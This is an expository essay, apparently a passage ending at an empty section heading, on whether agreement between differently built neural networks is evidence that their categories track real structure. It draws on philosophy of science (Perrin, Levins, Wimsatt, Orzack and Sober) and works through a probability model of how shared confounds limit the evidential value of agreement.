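# Robustness analysis across varied learners: what agreement between differently built systems shows about the world

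## Learners, their representations and the question of natural categories

Robustness analysis tests a result by trying to obtain it in different ways. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one work on different principles, so if both give 60 degrees for the same bath, the water is probably at 60 degrees. Over the past decade or so, researchers have begun to apply similar reasoning to artificial neural networks. Networks with different data, tasks and architectures often sort things in similar ways, and some researchers take this as a sign that the categories follow divisions in the world. Such categories are usually called *natural*, meaning that their boundaries come from the structure of the world and not from the system that draws them. Researchers disagree about how strongly agreement between networks supports the conclusion that a category is natural, partly because they mean different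 things by it.

### How a learner groups its inputs

A learner is a system that gets its internal settings from training on data. Nearly all learners today are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph goes in as a grid of brightness values, and a sentence as a string of numerical codes. Each layer turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, and the list at a chosen layer is the learner's representation of that input. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as an arrow from the origin.

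The individual numbers in the list mean little. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a survey of the evidence for common structure across learners, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that the same algorithm, run twice on the same data, gives the word "cat" two different arrows because each run starts from random values. But the position of the "cat" arrow relative to all the others stays the same.

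Suppose three learners each assign a vector of two numbers to a cat, a kitten and a truck. The numbers are invented, and real representations have hundreds or thousands of them. The similarity of two inputs is the product of their vectors' first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. These vectors have length one, so the similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

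| Learner | Cat | Kitten | Truck | Cat–kitten | Cat–truck | Kitten–truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Learners A and B give different vectors to every input, but their similarities match in every column because B's vectors are A's rotated by 90 degrees. Both group the kitten with the cat, while learner C groups the cat with the truck. C is also working properly. It may have been trained to sort things by whether they fit in a coat pocket, and neither a grown cat nor a truck does.

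Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) state this in general terms in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector to every input. Its kernel, *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩, gives the similarity of each pair of inputs, as the last three columns of the table do. An alignment metric measures how similar two kernels are as a single number. The more closely two learners' kernels match, the more similarly they group the same inputs.

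Vision learners and language learners take different inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them using pictures from Wikipedia paired with their captions. The vision learner's kernel compares picture *i* with picture *j*, the language learner's kernel compares caption *i* with caption *j*, and the metric compares the two kernels. People had already decided which words go with which picture when they made these pairs.

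### What can differ between two learners

The sensor is whatever turns events in the world into a learner's data, such as a camera or a spectrograph, which splits light by wavelength. A language model's sensor is people, who see snow, for example, and write the words that the model receives. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, such as the error in naming the object in a photograph or in filling in a patch hidden during training. The architecture is how the learner's parts are arranged, including how many layers there are and which parts feed into which. The designers fix it before training sets the weights.

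The data can also change while the sensor stays the same. ImageNet and Places365 both contain ordinary photographs, but ImageNet's are mainly of objects and Places365's are of scenes.

In practice, learners seldom differ in only one respect. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, objective and dataset, and a language model differs from a vision model in nearly everything. Agreement among such varied learners is more striking than agreement between near-copies, but when two of them disagree, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. The learners may also be less varied than they look. Huh and colleagues remark that the architectures and objectives used for images and for text have grown very similar in recent years.

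### Three claims that rest on agreement

The first claim is universality, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states as "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Here a *feature* is a direction in a layer's vector space, often just one neuron, and a *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The paper draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and takes its examples mainly from a vision network called InceptionV1. Curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, turned up in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. So did detectors for a boundary with coarse pattern on one side and fine pattern on the other, which the researchers had not expected to find. A couple of such low-level features also formed in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet.

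Olah and colleagues called the claim speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal. They also saw that it is hard to test, because a high correlation between neurons in two networks does not establish that the neurons detect the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will fire on many of the same photographs.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wentworth (2021) proposed that most physical systems can be described by short summaries that keep only what matters at a distance, and that most of the high-level concepts people use are summaries of this kind. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth calls such summaries abstractions, and later work on "natural latents" gives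 the idea a mathematical form. The hypothesis also includes a claim about learners, which Wentworth's slides put as "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

This does not mean that every mind has every concept. In the comments under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he grants that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would probably never form the concept of snow. But he denies that two people's intuitive notions of snow could differ by an arbitrarily small amount, because he thinks natural abstractions are discrete. The hypothesis therefore allows for a learner that lacks a category, but not for two learners with slightly different versions of it. A commenter in the same discussion distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from a "unique" one, that there is a single natural set of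 them, and took the existence of rival schools within a science as evidence against the second. The distinction matters because learners have no particular reason to agree on one set of summaries if many are equally good.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the broadest of the three. According to Huh and colleagues, networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Events in the world leave traces in both pictures and text. They conjecture that a learner that models either kind of trace well enough will recover which events tend to occur together. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of what is outside, which stand for the training data. They offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world and some measurements. Among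 the 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations, and language models that were better at predicting text had representations closer to those of vision models.

So the hypothesis predicts that models will grow more alike as they improve. As of 2026, it remains unsettled. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges it on technical grounds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the pattern of relations among inputs still matches across vision and language models after calibration, but that the match weakens substantially as the test requires closer agreement in distances.

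### Two readings of "natural"

Suppose every learner anyone tries puts cats in one group and trucks in another. On a weak reading, the grouping is a structure in the data, so any competent system trained on those photographs would find it. A stronger reading is that the grouping exists in the world independently of the observer, so a creature with different senses and interests would also arrive at it, provided it could detect cats and trucks.

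Learners with quite different sensors can agree about dragons, even though dragons don't exist. In an example from Ramidi and Scharp, the English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word lies near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters.

The Platonic hypothesis allows both readings. Huh and colleagues write about the world outside the cave, but they also allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. In that case, the only reality for models to converge on is the joint distribution of the observations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise separates a modest version, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, from a metaphysical one. It argues that the metaphysical version still needs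 an account of what fixes the content of a representation, since without one a spurious correlation can be mistaken for something real. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) stays closer to the weak reading, examining whether agents that learn from a similar data distribution should share aspects of their internal representations.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, defines two older terms from the philosophy of science. Structural realism holds that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, while structural idealism holds that people impose them on experience in order to organise and predict. Culcu suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. That is right, but the same convergence would also follow if people had put the pattern into the photographs by choosing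 what to photograph. Changing the architecture can separate the learner's contribution from the data's, but it cannot separate what the people who made the data contributed from what the world did.

Ramidi and Scharp take a position between the two readings. They attribute the common structure to patterns in the world as humans experience it, and they allow that it may be "Earth-universal", meaning that everything that learns from data made under human conditions on this planet would share it, but an intelligence from elsewhere might not.

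### Five theses, and which depend on which

Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five of them, all about embeddings, the vectors a learner assigns.

| Thesis | What it asserts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment | Embeddings from different languages and modalities have a common structure | None of the others |
| Convergent Alignment | The common structure is growing | Representational Alignment |
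| Alignment Accuracy | The common structure represents the world accurately | Representational Alignment |
| Increasing Accuracy | Its accuracy is increasing | Alignment Accuracy |
| Platonic Representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment Accuracy |

The list branches after the first claim. Convergent Alignment supports none of the claims below it in the table, because networks could grow more alike while all of them moved away from the truth. Accuracy could also rise while the amount of common structure stayed the same. Ramidi and Scharp accept Representational Alignment, reject Platonic Representation and take no stand on the other three. They complain that Huh and colleagues defend all five without really distinguishing them.

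The complaint is partly fair. Huh and colleagues do expect alignment to increase with performance, and they offer this as a sign of growing accuracy. But they use "reality" to mean the events that generate the observations, and their formal account does not require those events to be fundamental. The last thesis in the table has the same name as their hypothesis but is much stronger.

Ramidi and Scharp cite the dragons against that stronger thesis, along with words like "the" and "if", which do not seem to be about anything in the world. They also cite John Locke's experiment, in which water at room temperature feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in warm water. Their last example is *grue*, a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every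 emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet people expect all emeralds to be green. This example supports more than they use it for. Data from before 2050 fit both words equally well, so if a hundred learners all settle on green, the data alone cannot explain the choice. The learners must share some preference about how to generalize from the data.

In the argument from agreement, the step from Representational Alignment to Alignment Accuracy needs the most scrutiny. Comparing learners with each other can show that they share a structure, and comparing older models with newer ones can show that this shared structure is growing. Showing that the structure is accurate takes a further argument, and robustness analysis is the main candidate.

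### Robustness analysis and robust models

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word robustness in a different sense. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition that covers both senses: a target is robust to a modifier if the target stays fairly stable when someone intervenes on the modifier within a given range. In machine learning, the target is usually one model's performance, and the modifier is the data it meets. Researchers might test, for example, whether a model that grades eye disease still works on badly lit images from a clinic in Thailand, or whether a coloured patch in the scene can disable a self-driving car's vision system.

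Robustness analysis tests whether a finding (the target) holds when the means of reaching it (the modifier) varies. Philosophers of science usually trace the idea to Richard Levins and William Wimsatt. Here, the target is a category and the modifier is the learner. Machine-learning practitioners rarely test whether different learners arrive at the same category. Freiesleben and Grote observe that engineers who have a varied set of models typically merge them into an ensemble to get better predictions, and do not examine what the models have in common.

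Models with different architectures can agree on a category and still all fail on data from a new source. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays with the help of hooks at the edges of the images. If ten networks with different architectures were all trained on X-rays from that one source, and all sorted patients by the hooks, they would agree almost perfectly, but each would probably misdiagnose patients at another hospital.

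## Why agreement between independent methods is taken as a sign of reality

The ten imagined X-ray networks would agree because they all relied on the same irrelevant detail. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reality has to assume that nothing of this sort has happened. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. The methods have different faults, so whatever might mislead one of them would probably not mislead the others in the same way.
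3. If the result were an artefact, meaning that it came from the methods and not from the thing under study, different faults would have to lead to the same wrong answer. That is unlikely.
4. If the result were real, methods that work reasonably well would probably agree on it.
5. So the result is probably real.

The X-ray networks satisfy the first premise and fail the second. The argument also needs the fourth premise, which is easy to forget. If the methods were so crude that they would rarely agree even about something real, their agreement would be surprising whether or not the thing was real. How far agreement should raise confidence is a matter of probability, and depends heavily on how strongly the methods' errors are correlated.

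### Perrin and the number of molecules

Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, calls the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number the classic example. Avogadro's number, *N*, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (for water, about 18 grams). In the early twentieth century some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and Perrin set out to count them.

In one experiment he suspended tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules keep knocking them about, so they form a haze that thins with height. If *w* is the weight of a grain in water, the concentration at height *h* is

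*n*(*h*) = *n*(0) · e^(−*whN*/*RT*)

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature, both of which a physicist can measure without knowing *N*. If the concentration halves over a height *H*, then *N* = *RT* ln 2 / (*wH*). To take round numbers of about the right size, suppose a grain weighs 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water and the concentration halves every 0.03 millimetres at room temperature. Then *N* is about 7 × 10²³.

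Perrin also measured how far single grains moved. Einstein had shown in 1905 that the average squared distance a grain moves along one direction in time *t* is *RTt* / (3πη*aN*), where η is the viscosity of the water and *a* is the grain's radius. Another method uses radium, which emits alpha particles that each become a helium atom. Dividing the number of particles by the number of moles of helium collected gives *N* without any measurement of grains. Other methods start from the blue of the sky or the radiation of hot bodies. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed about a dozen values, most of them between 6 and 7 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

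If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for these calculations to agree even to within a factor of a thousand. The methods are not completely independent, since both experiments with grains depend on the size of the grain. But if Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10 per cent, the first experiment would have given a value about 25 per cent too low, because weight increases with the cube of the radius, while the second would have given a value about 9 per cent too low. The mistake could therefore have shown up as a disagreement between the two results. Methods that share an input can still check each other if an error in that input affects them differently.

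### Levins and Wimsatt

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, applied similar reasoning to mathematical models. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they cannot easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result robust, a "robust theorem", if all the models led to similar results, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

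Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to live under a wide range of conditions. His first model has two habitats, and as conditions move away from an organism's ideal, every type loses fitness at the same rate. The second has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness to spread across them. Levins noticed that both models are used to find the best possible population and leave out genetics, so he added a third with one gene in two variants, and the claim held in all three.

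He also gave an example of a theorem that is not robust, and it is the more instructive of the two. In the standard equation for population growth, a species that breeds faster has a smaller population on average. Another biologist had derived the same result from a quite different model with many predators and prey. Levins still rejected it, because he traced both results to one feature of the models. The growth rate *r* in them also controls how fast an oversized population crashes, which nobody had intended. He then added outside predation to the standard equation:

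d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K* − *px*

Here *x* is the size of the population, *K* is the number the environment can support, and *p* is the rate of predation. The population now settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which increases with *r*, reversing the original result. Levins discounted the agreement between the two earlier models because he could explain it without appealing to any fact about animals.

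Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, grouped measurements, experiments and models under robustness analysis. The analyst has to look for what stays the same across independent methods, work out how far the sameness extends, and explain where it fails. Wimsatt gave much of the credit to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who with Donald Fiske had devised a test of whether different ways of measuring a trait agree. Wimsatt held that all these practices serve to separate the real from the illusory.

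He supported this with a calculation from reliability engineering. Suppose each step in an argument fails with probability *p*₀. A chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*₀)^*m*, while *m* independent routes to the same conclusion all fail with probability *p*₀^*m*. If *p*₀ is 0.1, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, while three independent routes all fail one time in a thousand.

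The multiplication is valid only if an error in one route does not make an error in another more likely. If a single fault that occurs a tenth of the time would make all three routes fail, the chance that they all fail is one in ten. Wimsatt calls this *illusory robustness*, which arises when people wrongly presume, on weak evidence, that their methods are independent. He thought it could explain a broad class of bad inferences in science.

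### Does agreement among models count as evidence?

Wimsatt puts Perrin's methods and Levins's models under one heading, although each of Perrin's methods required new observations, of grains or of helium, while Levins could have written down all three of his models without making any. Philosophers now usually call it *measurement robustness* when different ways of detecting something agree, and *derivational robustness* when different modelling assumptions lead to the same conclusion without new data.

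The stock example of derivational robustness is the Volterra principle. In the simplest model of predators and prey, prey numbers *x* and predator numbers *y* change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = −γ*y* + δ*xy*

Prey multiply at rate α, predators die at rate γ, and the *xy* terms represent predators eating prey. The two populations balance when the number of prey is *x* = γ/δ and the number of predators is *y* = α/β. A poison that kills both species at the same rate lowers α and raises γ, so the balance shifts towards more prey and fewer predators, a result known as the Volterra principle. Fishing has the same effect, so the principle could help explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

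The equations include the false assumption that prey cannot hide. Lehtinen recounts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that modellers later let the prey hide and the principle still followed. Others derived it from simulations that track individual animals. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, rank such changes by size, from adjusting a number to replacing an assumption to switching to a different mathematical framework. They suggest that agreement across frameworks looks the most valuable, but examples are hard to find.

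Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that agreement between models is evidence about nature. Lehtinen restates their point in terms of probability. Let *R* be the Volterra principle and *E* some data from the field. How strongly *E* supports *R* depends on *p*(*E*|*R*), the probability of the data if the principle is true. Deriving *R* from another model does not change that probability, so the data support *R* no more than before.

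There would be an exception if biologists knew that at least one of their models was true, because whatever followed from every model would then be true as well. Houkes and colleagues show how demanding this condition is with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose a modeller varies how far the residents can see and gets the same result at every distance. This agreement shows something about real cities only if the modeller has reason to believe that the correct model is among those tried, and modellers usually know that all their models are false.

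Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied with a more careful account of robust theorems. A robust theorem is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a system with a certain structure will show a certain behaviour. For the Volterra principle, the structure is that more predators slow the growth of the prey population and more prey speed up the growth of the predator population. The evidence about nature comes from checking whether a real system has that structure, and from existing evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent such systems adequately, which Weisberg calls low-level confirmation.

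This reply gives agreement a role, but a smaller one than Levins had in mind. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, point out that robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints. If a physicist finds that weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface behave alike however stiff the springs are, that is no evidence that real surfaces have no friction.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a similar position for economics. They separate *substantial* assumptions, which the modeller hopes are realistic, from *tractability* assumptions, which are false but make the mathematics solvable. Economists have shown, for example, that industry clusters in one place when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. The result follows whether transport costs rise in a straight line with distance or a fraction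 of the goods "melts" on the way, as in the "iceberg" assumption. Neither assumption is accurate, but the result evidently does not depend on which one the modeller picks. Kuorikoski and colleagues grant that such agreement is not empirical confirmation, but it strengthens the inference from the substantial assumptions to the conclusion.

They were answering Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who in 2011 had criticised an earlier version of the account on two grounds. The first was that some false assumptions always remain. For example, a well-known model of how forests change over time held up when its author dropped the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions untested. The second was that models built with the same standard set of tools are seldom independent.

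The first criticism sets too high a standard. Every representation contains some falsehood, and confidence in a result can grow a little each time an assumption proves unnecessary. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to a similar attack by Margherita Harris, likewise distinguishes small gains in confidence, which do not require independent assumptions, from high confidence, which does. The criticism about toolboxes is harder to dismiss. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that modellers have an incentive to break their rivals' results, and so will try varied assumptions, but that helps only if the rivals use different tools. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) argues that Orzack and Sober's real concern was independence, and that their early critics focused too much on the role of data.

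Lehtinen's recent work explains how agreement among models can lead indirectly to empirical support. Climate models represent clouds and ice differently, but they all include the effect of rising carbon dioxide. Each model combines this shared part with its own assumptions about the rest to derive both past and future warming. Thermometers have recorded only the past warming. If both results depend on carbon dioxide and not on any one treatment of clouds, the recorded warming supports the shared part of the models, and through it the forecast. Both results have to be robust, because a forecast that only one model produced might depend on how that model treats clouds.

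In 2025 Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in a new objection. They argue that whatever follows from a model follows by logic alone. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners already know every logical truth, so on that theory a new derivation cannot change anyone's beliefs. Lehtinen answers that real modellers do not know in advance what their models imply, and can rationally change their minds when they find out. This seems right, but it means that the discovery is about the models. Lehtinen also accepts that the resulting support may never be very strong.

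### Eronen on believing in an entity

Eronen thinks that the long dispute over models has distracted philosophers from the stronger part of Wimsatt's idea. Orzack and Sober's objection does not apply when people detect or measure something in several independent ways, because each way adds its own observations. On Eronen's account, scientists are justified in believing that a thing is real to the degree that they can detect, measure, produce or derive it, or use it to explain things, in a variety of independent ways. What they are justified in believing at a given time may still turn out to be false.

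Eronen gives an example from research on the retina. In the 1960s Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of nerve cells in the retinas of cats and found three that behaved oddly, responding slowly and becoming steadily more active as the light got brighter. They named these cells "luminance units" but thought it "obviously risky" to conclude that they formed a distinct class. Decades later, a different line of research found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and respond even when all signals from the rods and cones are blocked. Biologists can now identify them by staining for the pigment, by recording their electrical activity and by knocking out genes. These cells make up 1 to 3 per cent of the cells of their type and very probably include the luminance units. Biologists now have much stronger justification for treating them as a separate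 kind than Barlow and Levick had.

Eronen admits that nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of independence. Statistical independence is too strict a requirement, since two good thermometers will always give correlated readings. As a minimum, Eronen requires that the methods not share any problematic or unconfirmed assumption. Schupbach instead ties the required diversity to the rival explanations that each new method can rule out. Some critics reject the whole approach. Robert Hudson argues that in the famous cases the scientists relied on one sufficiently reliable process, not on agreement. Eronen's account allows that this sometimes happens, because it treats robustness as one source of justification among others. In the retinal case, though, the single method available in the 1960s was not reliable enough, and the arrival of other methods settled the question.

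### Learners as models and as instruments

When a hundred networks with different architectures and objectives are trained on ImageNet, the architectures and objectives correspond to the simplifications that Levins varied between models, and the dataset corresponds to the assumption his models shared. If all hundred networks learn to separate cats from trucks, the grouping does not depend on any one designer's choices. But they all learned it from the same photographs, so Orzack and Sober's objection applies to their agreement.

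The comparison with Levins slightly understates the evidence behind the networks, because his models contained no data and even one trained network draws on a great many observations. James Woodward's "inferential robustness" is a closer match. Houkes and Vaesen describe it as drawing the same conclusion from data under different assumptions. If a hundred statisticians analyse one opinion poll, each with a different technique, and all find that support for a policy rises with age, the finding is probably not a quirk of anyone's technique. But the poll is still their only evidence, and if the pollster telephoned only people with landlines, all hundred analyses rest on the same unrepresentative sample.

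The dispute about logical truths suggests a test for whether a second learner's agreement with the first adds evidence about the world. Suppose someone with unlimited computing power has the first learner's data and knows exactly how an engineer will build and train the second, including its random starting values. If the second learner trains on the same data, this person can calculate its representations beforehand and will learn nothing by looking at them. If it trains on recordings from a new sensor, this person can't calculate them, because they depend on how the world affected that sensor. The second learner's agreement adds evidence about the world only in this second case.

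By this test, a learner that receives black-and-white copies of the first learner's photographs has no new evidence, although its inputs look different. A learner that receives new photographs from the same camera does have new evidence, but comparing the two learners is like repeating an experiment with the same apparatus. It guards against an unlucky sample but not against a fault in the lens. Learners with different sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, come closest to Perrin's methods, because a fault in the camera's lens would not affect the microphone.

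Different sensors are not enough to make two learners independent. Suppose one learner is trained on photographs of birds and another on recordings of birdsong, and both learn to predict species names supplied by the same ornithologist. The ornithologist has mistakenly split one species in two, according to whether the birds live in the mountains or on the coast. Many of the mountain photographs show snow, and many of the mountain recordings contain wind. Both learners could use these cues to learn the false division and even apply it successfully to new birds from the same places, so they would agree on a species distinction that does not exist.

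The sights and sounds make these learners like two instruments, but the names make them like two models with a common assumption. The distinction between measurement and derivational robustness therefore applies to each ingredient of a comparison separately, not to a pair of learners as a whole. Training each learner to fill in missing parts of its own pictures or recordings would remove the ornithologist's influence, but the snow and the wind would remain. Stegenga and Menon similarly argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent enough to justify an argument from robustness.

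Comparing vision models with language models also gives mixed evidence. A caption adds a person's judgement of what a photograph shows, so if the two kinds of model agree, an optical defect of cameras is unlikely to be the cause. But human eyesight and interests affect both the pictures and the captions, so the agreement cannot show whether a category depends on those human influences.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's worry about toolboxes also applies to neural networks. Changing a network's training settings is like adjusting a number in an equation, and changing its objective or wiring is like replacing an assumption. The equivalent of switching from equations to simulated animals would be comparing neural networks with another kind of learner, which researchers rarely do.

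Learners that share a dataset can still gain support by Lehtinen's indirect route. Suppose several networks trained on the same photographs of flowers divide what botanists regard as one species into two groups. Botanists predict that plants from different groups will not interbreed, try the crosses, and find that they fail. The failed crosses are new evidence for the division, and the networks' agreement makes it less likely that the successful prediction depends on a quirk of one network. This inference requires the networks to rely on the same feature of the flowers. Climate modellers can point to the part of each model that represents carbon dioxide, but neural networks are not built with a specific part for petal shape, so researchers first have to find out what each network is using.

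Eronen reports that critics of measurement robustness in general have asked how anyone can tell that very different methods have detected the same thing. The same problem arises for learners with different sensors. Perrin could tell because all his methods yielded values for one quantity with an agreed definition, but a category inside a learner comes with no definition. To compare a learner that uses photographs of birds with one that uses recordings of them, someone has to decide which photograph goes with which recording, and that person's judgement becomes one more thing the two learners have in common.

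## How much agreement is worth when learners are not independent

Supposedly separate learners may share photographs, labels or software, as well as the person who pairs the photographs with recordings. Anything they share can make their agreement less surprising, and so less informative. A simple probability model shows roughly how much less.

### Five independent learners

Suppose a researcher suspects that a bird listed in field guides as one species is really two. She trains five learners on photographs of the birds and checks whether the division appears in each learner's representations. For each learner, the probability that it appears is 0.9 if there are two species and 0.3 if there is only one. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

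A single report is three times as probable if the category is real as if it is not, since 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before multiplied by this figure, called the likelihood ratio. If the researcher began at even odds, one report raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

If the learners are independent, their ratios multiply. Five reports give 3⁵ = 243, which raises her probability from 50 to 99.6 per cent. But there are many ways to divide a set of birds, and most of them mean nothing, so perhaps she should have started lower. If she starts at 1 per cent, the same five reports raise her probability to 71 per cent.

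The multiplication requires *conditional independence*: once it is given whether the category is real, one learner's report tells nothing more about another's. If *H* is the hypothesis that the category is real, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two reports, then

*p*(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = *p*(*E*₁ | *H*) × *p*(*E*₂ | *H*)

*p*(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not *H*) = *p*(*E*₁ | not *H*) × *p*(*E*₂ | not *H*)

This differs from ordinary statistical independence, and neither implies the other. Eronen's two good thermometers give correlated readings, but once the temperature is given, the error in one may give no information about the error in the other. Learners that detect real categories should agree in the same harmless way. The problem arises when their errors are correlated. Stegenga and Menon prove that if both equations hold and each report supports the hypothesis on its own, two reports always support it more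 than one does.

### A shared confound

Now suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that something in the photographs makes all five learners report the category whether or not it is real. It might be the snow that appears behind the mountain birds. Otherwise the learners are independent, as before. The probability that all five report the category is now

if it is real: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.631

if it is not: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.102

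The likelihood ratio is 0.631 / 0.102, or about 6.2, down from 243 for independent learners. The researcher now reaches 86 per cent from even odds, and only 6 per cent from 1 per cent. The whole drop comes from the larger denominator, since the confound also slightly raises the numerator. Five independent learners would all make the same mistake about once in 400 cases, but with the confound they do so about once in ten.

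Training more learners on the same photographs does not repair this. With ten unanimous learners the ratio is about 4.1, lower than with five.

| Unanimous learners | Ratio with no confound | Ratio if confound has probability 0.01 | Ratio if confound has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 47.9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 35.5 | 4.1 |
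| 20 | 3.5 billion | 13.0 | 2.1 |

However many learners agree, the ratio in the last column cannot exceed 10, because unanimity has a probability of at most 1 if the category is real and at least 0.1 if it is not. If the confound has probability *c*, the ratio stays below 1/*c*. A researcher who wants a ratio of 100 therefore has to be about 99 per cent sure that no confound is misleading all her learners at once. Adding learners that the same confound would mislead can't give her that assurance.

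The ratio also falls after a certain point, because unanimity in a large group is more typical of the confound than of a real category. Ten independent learners that each miss a real category one time in ten would all find it only 35 per cent of the time, whereas the confound makes all ten report the category every time. Once four learners have agreed, a fifth will agree 95 per cent of the time if the category is not real and 91 per cent of the time if it is, so the fifth learner's agreement is weak evidence against the category.

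This fall depends on the assumption that the confound always misleads a learner, which may be too strong. Suppose instead that each learner picks up on the snow nine times in ten, the same rate as for a real category. Five unanimous learners then give a ratio of 9.6 and ten give almost exactly 10, so further agreement adds almost nothing but does not lower the ratio. The ceiling of 1/*c* holds in both versions, so it is the safer conclusion to draw from the model.

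A confound of this kind would be hard to notice. Suppose the researcher checks for correlated errors using many categories that she already knows to be real, each with its own one-in-ten chance of a confound. In the original version of the model, the correlation between two learners' reports is only about 0.01 for real categories, because the learners already report nearly all of them and a confound can add few more reports. For categories that are not real, the correlation is about 0.19, so to detect the confound she would have to test the learners on categories that she knows to be spurious.

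### The effective number of learners

Statisticians often discount correlated sources in a simpler way, by asking how many independent sources would be worth as much. Suppose *n* learners each estimate a quantity, such as the share of birds that belong to the second species. Their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two learners' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error with variance

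σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For independent learners it would be σ²/*n*. The correlated learners are therefore worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this is their effective number. Twenty learners with ρ = 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more would never bring the figure above 1/ρ, which in this case is 2. With ρ = 0.1, the same twenty count as 6.9, and the limit is 10. Correlations large enough to matter are not just a theoretical worry, since researchers have measured substantial ones between the errors of different language models.

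The effective number can mislead when the evidence is unanimity rather than an average. With the correlation of 0.19 from the bird example, five learners count as 2.8 and ten as 3.7, yet the likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement falls from 6.2 to 4.1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.8 would give the five learners a ratio of more than 20, over three times too high. A correlation of 0.19 may come from many small overlaps between pairs of learners, or from a rare event in which all of them fail together. The formula gives the same effective number in both cases, but unanimity is much weaker evidence when all the learners could fail at once.

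### Peoples and climate models with common ancestors

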